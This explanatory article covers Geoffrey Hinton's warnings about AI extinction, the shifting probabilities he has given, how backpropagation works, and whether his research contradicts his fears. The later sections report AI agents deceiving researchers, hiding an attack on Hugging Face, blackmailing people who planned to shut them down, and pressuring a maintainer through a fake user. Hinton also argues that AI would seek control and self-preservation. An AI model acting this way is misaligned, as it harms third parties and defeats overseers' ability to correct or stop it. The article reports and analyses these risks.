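# Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI extinction and the charge that his research contradicts them

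## Who Hinton is and what the dispute is about

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and psychologist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. He shared the Turing Award for 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics for 2024. Since the spring of 2023 he has publicly warned that AI systems may outthink people, take control from them and possibly kill them all. He usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton warned of "alien beings" again on 20 November, speaking to Kennedy (2026) for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

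Huang attacks Hinton as a forecaster, while other critics focus on his research. They point out that he kept searching for new ways to make machines learn until late in his career, and argue that someone who thought the result might kill everyone would have stopped. Whether that argument is fair depends on the technical details of his research and on a few dates.

### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

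A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) compares the units to neurons and the connections to synapses, the junctions between neurons. Training can make the connections stronger or weaker. To calculate a unit's value, the program multiplies the value of each unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The connection strengths, called weights, hold what the network has learned, such as how to spot a cat, so nobody writes a rule for that into the program. Anyone who copies the weights to a second machine copies the skill too, and several of Hinton's fears depend on this.

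Learning therefore means changing weights, and a learning method is a rule for changing them in response to data. By the late 1950s, researchers could train networks with one layer of adjustable weights, but those networks had severe limits. Nobody had a good way to train deeper ones, and AI researchers had largely given up on the approach by the early 1970s, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Deeper networks are hard to train because they have hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. When a network gives a wrong answer, the data show what the output should have been, but not what any hidden unit should have done.

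Backpropagation gets round this by working backwards from the error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) sets out the rule in a few equations, and a toy network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show how it works.

In this example, the network's input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. The weight from the input to the hidden unit is 0, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 2. The output unit's total also includes a constant of −1, called a bias. In the first step, the forward pass, the hidden unit's total is 1 × 0 = 0, which the squeezing function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns into 0.5. The output unit's total is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which the function also turns into 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

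Now the backward pass. The error E is half the square of the gap between the actual and the desired output, here 0.125. For each weight, the method works out how fast E would change if that weight went up a little:

- At the output unit, the gap (0.5 − 1) times the slope of the squeezing function at that point (0.25) gives −0.125. A bigger total there would mean a smaller error.
- For the weight between the hidden unit and the output, multiply −0.125 by the hidden unit's value, 0.5. The result is −0.0625.
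- For the weight between the input and the hidden unit, carry the signal back across the connection: −0.125 × 2 (the weight) × 0.25 (the slope at the hidden unit) × 1 (the input), which also comes to −0.0625.

Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the error, by the rule Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w, where ε is a step size the programmer picks. With a step size of 1, both weights rise by 0.0625, to 0.0625 and 2.0625. When the network runs forward again with the bias unchanged, it outputs about 0.516, which is slightly less wrong. Training repeats this process for many examples and, in a modern system, for billions of weights at a time.

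In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on small problems. One network learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another was trained on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, and then got the remaining four right. The main novelty was that the network had found useful features by itself. Its hidden units had come to represent features such as nationality and generation, which the input did not spell out.

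In the last paragraph of their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that their method, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and they recommended looking for "more biologically plausible ways" of doing the same job. Hinton was continuing that search when, in late 2022, he published Forward-Forward, a learning method that replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Because the search began in 1986 and his fear dates from 2023, he can't have started it in defiance of that fear, but this doesn't settle whether he should have stopped sooner.

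### A search for how the brain learns

Hinton traces his interest in the brain to high school, when a friend told him that a memory might be spread over many brain cells instead of stored in a few. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says, "My mission in life was always to understand how the brain learns," and adds, "I sort of failed at that." He took his first degree in experimental psychology and his doctorate in artificial intelligence. He moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, and on his page there he says he aims to discover a learning procedure that is "efficient at finding complex structure" in large datasets and to show that the brain learns to see in the same way.

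The first part of that aim, if it succeeds, is capabilities research, meaning work that lets AI systems do more or work more cheaply. The second part is brain science. Hinton described the two as one project, so his motive is a poor guide to the effects of his work. Someone who is purely curious about the brain can still give the AI industry a better tool.

Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams "rediscovered" backpropagation, as Hsu puts it, though accounts of Hinton's career often credit him with inventing it. Other researchers had worked out the core of the method in the 1970s, and the three acknowledged in their 1986 paper that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. Hinton has credited the basic idea to Rumelhart. Hinton's own contribution was to show that the method produced interesting features, and he then kept working for a quarter of a century on networks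 that, according to Hsu, could not consistently beat other kinds of machine learning.

Success came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that recognises the contents of photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes how it was trained to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 classes. The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and nearly all of them were weights. Hinton was the principal investigator, working with his graduate student Ilya Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky. He told Hsu that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize". Sutskever believed that neural networks would improve as the supply of data grew. Krizhevsky did the training on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

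Hsu notes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. The learning method was by then 26 years old, but the web had since made more data available and graphics chips had provided more computing power. The long delay is a reason to doubt that a new learning method must advance AI, since even the most successful one needed better hardware first.

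Fortune (2023) reported that Google bought the three men's company in 2013 for $44 million. Hinton worked at Google half-time until 2023 and became a vice president and engineering fellow. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Hinton later shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for what the Association for Computing Machinery called "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, according to U of T News' *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of Computing', given to Hinton*. He also shared the Nobel Prize with the physicist John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, a network from the mid-1980s with its own learning method. The network learns to pick out characteristic elements in a kind of data and can then produce new examples of that kind. Hinton spent his career devising learning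 methods, whatever theory of the brain he held at the time.

### The change of mind in 2023

For most of those years he did not think machines smarter than people were close. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said in a May 2023 interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. "Obviously, I no longer think that." At a talk in Cambridge the same year, covered by the New Statesman, he went further, saying he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, which had millions of years of evolution behind it. The two accounts don't quite agree on whether he had thought such machines were possible, but in both he did not expect them soon.

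Large language models changed that, especially GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports part of Hinton's reasoning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT had, by Hinton's figures, between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4, he said, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single person. He suggested that it might therefore have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain. Digital systems can also share copies of what they know almost instantly, which people can't do.

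The arithmetic is loose, because a weight in a computer and a synapse in a brain may not be comparable units, and nobody has a good way to count what a person knows. Hinton offered the idea only as a possibility. But it reversed his assumption of decades that the brain had the better learning method and that machines should try to match it. The reversal also complicates his critics' case. If backpropagation already works better than whatever the brain does, a more brain-like method is a less obvious route to smarter machines than Hinton would once have supposed.

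Sources differ slightly on when Hinton changed his mind. He said in Cambridge that he had "suddenly changed my mind" a few months earlier, which suggests the beginning of 2023. Popular Science, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that his opinion of the new language systems shifted in 2022, which would mean his first doubts arose around the same time as Forward-Forward rather than after it.

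### Leaving Google

The press presented Hinton's departure from Google as a resignation on principle. Hamilton reported that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Hinton later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway, but chose the timing so that he could speak freely to a *New York Times* reporter on 1 May 2023. He had turned 75 the previous December, which supports his account.

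His explanation at the time was slightly different. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying he left so that he could talk "about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". The two statements can both be true if he was about to retire and chose the date carefully. He was also correcting a claim that he had left in order to attack Google, which he wrote "has acted very responsibly".

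None of this makes the warning less sincere, but it does mean that Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than the headlines implied, so his departure is weak evidence of how seriously he takes the risk. He also told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. By the end of 2025 he was telling Zhao that he was "a bit old" for further research and that his new mission was to warn people.

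### What he warns of, and the charge against him

Hinton moves between several outcomes when he talks about the danger, and reports often blur them. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The word describes what a machine can do, so a superintelligent machine might in principle stay obedient. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs, whether or not people survive. Alan Turing expected one in 1951, when he wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in the New Statesman). Extinction is the death of all human beings, which is narrower than either takeover or "catastrophe", a word that can cover almost anything very bad.

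An AI takeover would not necessarily kill anyone. Hinton has proposed that engineers build superintelligent systems to care for people as a mother cares for her infant. In that future, he told Zhao, "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". People would be alive and well looked after but not in charge, so this would still be a takeover, though one that Hinton would welcome. Extinction could also come without a takeover, if people used AI to make a weapon that killed everybody. Hinton treats misuse by people as a separate and more urgent risk.

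Any estimate of the danger has to specify the outcome. The chance that AI takes over and then kills everyone can't be larger than the chance that it takes over, and may be much smaller. When Hinton explained to Zhao what he had wanted to say in 2023, he spoke of AI that "may just take over". Constantin describes the 10 to 20 percent figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Critics say Hinton's research contradicts his warnings. He says that AI may take control from people or kill them all, yet until at least the end of 2022 he was looking for new learning methods that could have made AI more capable. The critics conclude that he either doesn't believe the warning as firmly as he states it, or believed it and continued the research anyway. To judge this charge, readers need to know what Hinton believes, what research he did and when, and what such a belief would require of a researcher.

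## The probabilities Hinton has given

In March 2023 a CBS News interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He would not give a number and said only that it was "not inconceivable". Later that year he put the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for people at about 10 percent, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Interviewers have since usually reported his answer as 10 to 20 percent, but the event and the time span that figure refers to have both changed several times.

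The table lists the main statements in date order. A dash means that no time span accompanies the figure.

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS News interview | None ("not inconceivable") | AI wipes out humanity | — |
| 2023 | First numerical estimate | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences | — |
| 2024 | Talk | Above 50% (own view); 10–20% (allowing for other people's views) | Existential threat | — |
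| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, *Today* | 10–20% | An AI apocalypse, reported as extinction | 30 years, as reported |
| April 2025 | CBS interview | 10–20%, a "wild guess" | AI takeover | — |
| August 2025 | Ai4 conference | 10–20%, repeated by the press | AI wipes out humanity | — |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone | 10 years |
| 13 October 2026 | *Guardian* interview | 10–20%, repeated by the press | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" |
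| 21 October 2026 | *El País* interview | 1%, in the headline | AI "will destroy us" | — |

The first two entries are weaker claims than they seem. "Not inconceivable" means only that the chance is above zero. His 10 percent estimate from 2023 was for catastrophic consequences, and a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so someone could accept that estimate and still think extinction very unlikely.

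### His own view and the figure he gives in public

At a talk in 2024, Hinton said he personally thought the existential threat from AI was more than 50 percent likely to come true. He said he doesn't usually give that number because other informed people think the risk is lower, and that his estimate of 10 to 20 percent was an attempt to take their opinions into account.

Hinton was giving two different kinds of estimate. His own-view estimate is the probability he reaches from his own reasons, before allowing for what others think. His pooled estimate also gives weight to the opinions of other informed people. The two numbers are far apart, and most people who quote the pooled estimate of 10 to 20 percent treat it as his own view.

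There is more than one way to pool opinions, and the choice matters a good deal. If one person puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent and another, equally well-informed, puts it at 1 percent, the simplest method is to average the two, which gives (50 + 1) / 2 = 25.5 percent.

The other common method works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

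- A probability of 50 percent is odds of 50/50, or 1.
- A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1/99, or about 0.0101.
- The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(1 × 1/99), or about 0.1005.
- To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.1005 / 1.1005 is about 0.091, or 9 percent.

The same two opinions therefore give 25.5 percent by the simple average or 9 percent by the odds method. The methods differ most in how they treat extreme views. If the sceptic says 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the simple average only falls from 25.5 to 25.0 percent, even though the sceptic's estimate is a hundred times lower. The odds method's answer drops to about 1 percent. The weakness of the odds method is that a single answer of exactly zero, such as the one 凤凰网 reports Huang gave, makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever everyone else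 thinks.

Hinton's range was a rough judgement, but the invented case gives some idea of how far he may be deferring to other people. Suppose his own estimate is 50 percent and the sceptics' is 1 percent. With a simple weighted average, he reaches 10 to 20 percent by giving his own estimate between 18 and 39 percent of the weight. With a geometric average of the odds, he has to give it between 52 and 70 percent. He would therefore be deferring mostly to the sceptics under the first method, but trusting himself more than them under the second.

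If capable people have looked at the same evidence and are less worried, Hinton has some reason to suspect a mistake in his own reasoning and to pool his estimate with theirs. He had already been wrong for decades about how soon machines might overtake people. But pooling works best when people have made up their minds separately, and AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other. Hinton has also given a reason to discount some of the opinions he is pooling. In a reply to Huang reported by 凤凰网, he said that nobody can assess this risk scientifically because nothing like it has happened before, so everyone goes by gut feeling, and that people's gut feelings tend to match their economic interests. If so, he should give less weight to sceptics who make money from AI. That would move his pooled estimate back up towards his own view, unless the sceptics without a financial stake are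 just as unworried.

Readers can also misuse a pooled figure by counting the same experts twice. This happens when someone hears "10 to 20 percent" and lowers it because many experts disagree with Hinton. In the invented case, averaging the pooled 25.5 percent with the sceptic's 1 percent again lowers it to about 13 percent. Doing the same with odds lowers 9 percent to about 3 percent. Anyone combining expert opinions needs Hinton's own estimate rather than his pooled one.

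The distinction also affects the charge of inconsistency, because a researcher who privately thinks disaster more likely than not has more to explain than one who puts it at 10 percent. But Hinton gave both numbers in 2024, well after he published Forward-Forward, so neither is direct evidence of what he believed while working on it.

### The same range for different events

In December 2024 a presenter on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. According to 凤凰网's account, he said not really, and put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister who was in the studio, pointed out that the number was going up. Hinton replied that, if anything, it had gone up.

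Hinton had just doubled the top of his range, and he described this as hardly a change. This suggests his figures are too rough for a move from 10 to 15 percent to count as news.

In that exchange Hinton did not use the word "extinction" or mention a time span, but both appeared in the coverage. *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI*, on the Greek news site Protothema, opens with the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. Its next paragraph gives the 10 to 20 percent figure as the chance of "catastrophic consequences for humanity", which could mean far fewer deaths than extinction.

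In April 2025 Hinton warned on CBS that AI could take control of humans, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He again put the probability at 10 to 20 percent, called it a "wild guess" and said the real figure was more than 1 percent and less than 99. Those limits are probably his most honest statement about the probability, though hardly anyone who takes the question seriously would give a figure outside them.

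If 10 to 20 percent is the chance of a takeover, the chance of extinction by takeover is lower, unless every takeover is fatal. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a takeover were 15 percent and the chance that a takeover kills everyone were 50 percent, the chance of extinction by takeover would be 7.5 percent. Hinton must think that people could survive some takeovers, given his proposal for motherly AI.

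He made that proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. In its coverage, CNN wrote that he had warned of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humans. In April, the same range had referred to an AI takeover. Constantin repeated the extinction version in October 2026. Reporters are not solely to blame for the change, because Hinton gives the same range when asked about an "apocalypse", a takeover and the end of humanity. He is probably using one number for "this could go terribly wrong" rather than estimating each outcome separately.

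### Ten percent within ten years

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had resigned with a public warning about the race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, then said there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, which is the most clearly defined event in the record. CBS News reported the claim in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and on 9 September Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about it on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

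Hinton was responding to Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that all humans will die within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Unusually, both the event and the time span were clear. Hinton was calling Hubinger's number reasonable, while allowing that other estimates could be reasonable too.

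The News International misreported Hinton's estimate, although it quoted him accurately. A few lines above the quotation, it says he told the BBC that there is "over a 10% probability" of extinction within ten years. "Over" was part of the claim the interviewer put to him, and Hinton answered with 10 percent and a caveat. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Business Insider*'s coverage, kept the caveat but credited the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger. By October, the other 凤凰网 article had reported that Hinton himself put the chance above 10 percent.

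A 10 percent chance within ten years may be a good deal worse than the 10 to 20 percent within 30 years that newspapers reported in 2024. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over a decade is about 1.05 percent a year, or 27 percent over 30 years. The 2024 range works out to between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year.

But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If most of the danger falls in the few years when machines first overtake people, and those years fall within the coming decade, the chance of disaster could be nearly the same over ten years as over 30. In that case Hinton may have changed only his estimate of when machines will overtake people. Some of his other remarks on *Newsnight* suggest this. According to the *Business Insider* summary on 凤凰网, he said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. The summary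 presents these as estimates of when the disaster might come. But in 2023 he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years" away, so he may have been talking about the arrival of superintelligence again.

Coverage that week also conflated loss of control with extinction. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but the accompanying summary quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which describes a takeover rather than extinction.

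### A number meant as a signal

Hinton has become more open about the guesswork in his estimates. Later in September, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton considers loss of control a serious possibility and thinks even specialists can only guess how likely it is. When the *Guardian* asked him in October about Huang's complaint that the figure is unscientific, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin reports him saying that if you heard a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

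The comparison works because most people would refuse to board whether the risk was 1, 10 or 20 percent, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten still leads to the same choice. It works less well when the choice depends on the size of the risk. Someone who expects AI to save lives by curing diseases, and is weighing those lives against the danger, may need to know whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 20, and they can't learn that from a gut feeling. The passenger can also wait for the next bus, but it isn't clear what waiting would mean for humanity as a whole.

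Hinton's figures can therefore support the claim that a well-informed person thinks the danger is far from negligible, but they are too rough for a calculation that needs the number to be right to within a few points. A chart of his estimates over time would mostly show changes in what interviewers asked him. Romero (2023) made a similar complaint about the coverage in May 2023, in the first week of Hinton's public warnings, arguing in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* that most journalists and most of their readers had misinterpreted or mischaracterised his claims. The subtitle was "In science, unknowns should be treated as such". Giving a percentage makes it harder to treat the risk as unknown, because a percentage looks like a measurement even when the person giving it calls it a wild guess.

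### The 1 percent headline

On 21 October 2026, eight days after the *Guardian* interview, *El País* published a conversation with Hinton from Tenerife, where he was attending the Starmus science festival. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "I'm not a doomer" and that there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us". A doomer is someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity.

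The first half of the quotation is consistent with a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. That leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance of avoiding it, and a person who thinks so can fairly refuse the label. Of Hinton's figures, only the 2024 estimate of his own view, which was above 50 percent, is hard to reconcile with that part of the quotation.

The 1 percent is much harder to reconcile with Hinton's other statements. Six weeks earlier, on *Newsnight*, he had said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent, according to the *Business Insider* summary on 凤凰网. A drop from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the odds elevenfold, from 1:9 to 1:99. Someone who had spent two years saying that his estimate was, if anything, rising would normally explain such a change.

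Hinton may have meant 1 percent as a minimum. "At least a 1 percent chance" would fit his statement on CBS in 2025 that the figure was above 1 and below 99, and an editor could easily have dropped "at least" when shortening the quotation for a headline. It is less convincing to say that he was describing a different event. "Destroy us" is narrower than a takeover, but the *Newsnight* question was about the death of all humans, which is just as narrow, and he accepted 10 percent as reasonable there. A shorter time span would explain the gap better, though the headline doesn't give one. Or he may have changed his mind.

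Translation is another possible cause. In the original Spanish headline, as reposted from El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), Hinton denies being a "catastrofista" (catastrophist), a broader word than "doomer". The wording differs more clearly in the opening paragraph, which in both editions describes how Hinton used to explain his work with a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. The line is about seeing something "technically sweet" in the English edition but "algo grandioso" (something magnificent) in the Spanish, which is a different reason for building a bomb. Translation is less likely to change a number than an adjective, but it may change the qualifiers around the number, such as "at least" or "more than".

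The headline alone doesn't show which of these is right. It is weak evidence that Hinton has cut his estimate, and it would be a mistake to average the 1 percent into his other figures or quote it as his new position. His tone did not soften afterwards. A month later he told Kennedy that the "alien beings" could threaten mankind. People who have just cut their estimate of a risk to a tenth don't usually talk that way, though someone who believed in a 1 percent chance of extinction still could, since 1 percent of eight billion lives is 80 million.

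## Why Hinton expects danger and what he asks for

Hinton's reasoning for his percentages has changed little since 2023. It starts with a machine that is only carrying out a person's request.

### Why an ordinary goal could lead to a takeover

An AI system that needs instructions for every step isn't much use for a complicated job. In a 2023 radio interview with Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker*, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton explained that to be effective, a system has to make its own subgoals, meaning smaller goals that serve a bigger one. His example was a traveller who wants to get back to the United States and knows, without being told, that this means getting to an airport.

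Gaining more control is a subgoal that helps with nearly any goal, and Hinton expects a capable system to work that out quickly. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes him naming another such subgoal, staying alive, since a system can't finish its task once it has been switched off. Because people can switch it off or overrule it, the system has a reason to take those powers away from them, even if its task is harmless.

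The system doesn't need to feel ambition or fear. Hinton compares it to a chess computer, which has no inner self that thinks about winning but still tries to win because its designers built it to.

Hinton accepts the common reply that a truly intelligent machine would know what its users meant. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI given the task of reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist understands his victims. Hinton said that today's systems care mainly about achieving the goal they have, and that "their main concern is not our well-being".

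AI companies do try to make their systems care. One standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In November 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique. Both regard it as a temporary fix, according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). Hinton said a model can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

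A weaker point in the argument is the step from "control would help" to "the system will take control". Owning the airline would help the traveller too, but travellers don't try to buy airlines, because a ticket is far cheaper. A machine of roughly human ability would often find, in the same way, that taking control was much harder than reaching its goal by other means. Taking control is only worth the trouble if it is easy, so the argument only works for a system much more capable than the people in its way. Hinton seems to recognise this. In Ma's account, he says that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control, because that would be the way to get things done.

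He also points to recent incidents. In September, Wood reports, he told ABC Radio that models in tests had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been told to find a way to exploit a software flaw. According to Ma, they also worked together to deceive the researchers and hide what they had done.

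Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). He has a point, since a properly sealed test environment would have kept the agents in. But Hinton's argument is about why agents would deceive anyone, which a faulty seal doesn't explain. The incidents partly support his argument because they are evidence that agents will deceive people to get a task done, though not that they will seek lasting control over human affairs.

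### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's other main argument concerns how fast machines can learn. He told Rothman that this was the argument that made him feel he had to speak out.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the same neural network and gives each copy different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change to reduce its errors. The company then averages those changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one also learns from the data given to the others.

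Two copies and a single weight are enough to show why this works. Both copies start with the weight at 2. The first copy's data call for a rise of 0.06, and the second's for a fall of 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.02, so both copies move to 2.02 and are identical again. Each change is proportional to the slope of the error, ∂E/∂w, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

∂/∂w [(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N] = (∂E₁/∂w + ∂E₂/∂w + … + ∂E_N/∂w) / N

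For a single step, averaging gives exactly the change that one copy would have made after going through all the data itself. Together, 10,000 copies get through 10,000 times as much data in about the same time, plus the time needed to exchange the changes. If the copies train separately for many steps before averaging, they diverge, and averaging only approximates what one copy would have learned from all the data.

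People can't do this, because the method requires every copy to have the same connections doing the same jobs. Each person's brain is wired differently, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. Hinton calls learning tied to its hardware in this way "mortal computation". A digital network can outlive its hardware, because its weights will run on another machine. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said in May 2023, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

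People have to use language instead, which is slow. Hinton told the same audience that if he knows a lot of quantum mechanics and wants someone else to know it, he faces "a long, painful process" of getting them to understand.

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. By a common estimate, written English carries about one bit of information per letter, since a reader can guess much of what comes next. A 20-word sentence of about 100 letters therefore carries about 100 bits. By Hinton's upper figure, ChatGPT has a trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they come to 16 trillion bits, equivalent to 160 billion such sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every eight seconds, day and night, would need about 40,000 years to say them all, while a data link carrying ten billion bits a second could send the weights in about 27 minutes.

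The comparison overstates the machine's advantage. Each weight takes up 16 bits, but much of that space may hold nothing useful. A sentence can also teach more than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. But the gap is so large that these corrections hardly matter. If only a thousandth of the bits were useful, the speaker would still need 40 years to convey them.

Rothman pointed out, when describing ChatGPT's ready access to facts, that knowing more isn't the same as being cleverer. Brown reports Hinton's answer that a system with more data can also find new patterns, just as a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients could not. Hinton also rejects the idea that language models only complete sentences. He told Rothman that choosing the next word well draws on more or less everything a person has ever learned,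 so a good system has to understand how the world works.

The doctor example is a good answer for medicine, where there are plenty of records to learn from. It is less convincing for problems with little data, such as predicting how a particular government would react to an unprecedented crisis. Hinton uses pooled learning to explain how machines could get far enough ahead of people to take control easily, but it doesn't give them a reason to harm anyone.

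### Persuasion and the off switch

Hinton told Rothman that cutting a dangerous AI system off from levers and buttons would not help, because it could persuade people to press them. Brown quotes him as saying, "It turns out if you can manipulate people ..." In May 2023 Hinton said that models could learn to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

That was an apparent reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and it supports only part of his claim. The crowd entered the building, but the officials inside still certified the election that night. Persuading everyone with access to an off switch to cooperate would be harder for a machine than persuading a crowd.

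Hinton thinks the difference in intelligence would make up for this. At the Toronto event he compared a person supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Christiano told the same audience about a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then set up a second agent to pose as a user of the product and pressure the code's human maintainer. Persuading a society not to switch AI off would mean using the same tactic on a much larger scale.

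All this makes a better case for an AI takeover than for extinction. Control may help with almost any goal, but killing everyone helps only if people are in the way and can't be moved aside more easily. Hinton often makes the extinction claim conditional. He told Kennedy that a superintelligence could easily get rid of us if it "saw us as an obstacle". When ABC Radio asked how, he mentioned engineered viruses and attacks on power and water systems, then said that listing methods missed the point, because the task is to make sure the system never wants to get rid of us.

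### From "far too late" to a ban

In May 2023, days after his departure from Google became public, Hinton said that it might be rational to stop developing AI but that it was naive to expect this to happen. He argued that Google could not stop competing with Microsoft, that the United States could not stop competing with China, and that AI had too many uses in medicine for its development to stop. By then, more than 27,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Hinton was not among them.

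On 30 May he did sign the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it too because it didn't call for a halt to any work.

Hinton was gloomier in the radio interview, broadcast that November. He told Rothman that people might have been better off without AI, as they might have been without fossil fuels, but "it's far too late". He said a powerful world government might possibly have stopped it, though he doubted even that. When Rothman asked what should be done, Hinton said, "I have no advice," and hoped that clever young people would find a way to stop AI from ever wanting to take over.

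In October 2023, Hinton and 23 other experts published policy proposals that included spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In April 2025, according to Rogelberg, Hinton complained that big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and said that the public had to put pressure on governments.

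Hinton's own proposal for keeping people safe, made at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, was to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it. He said a mother looking after her baby was "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The baby has this control only because its mother cares what happens to it.

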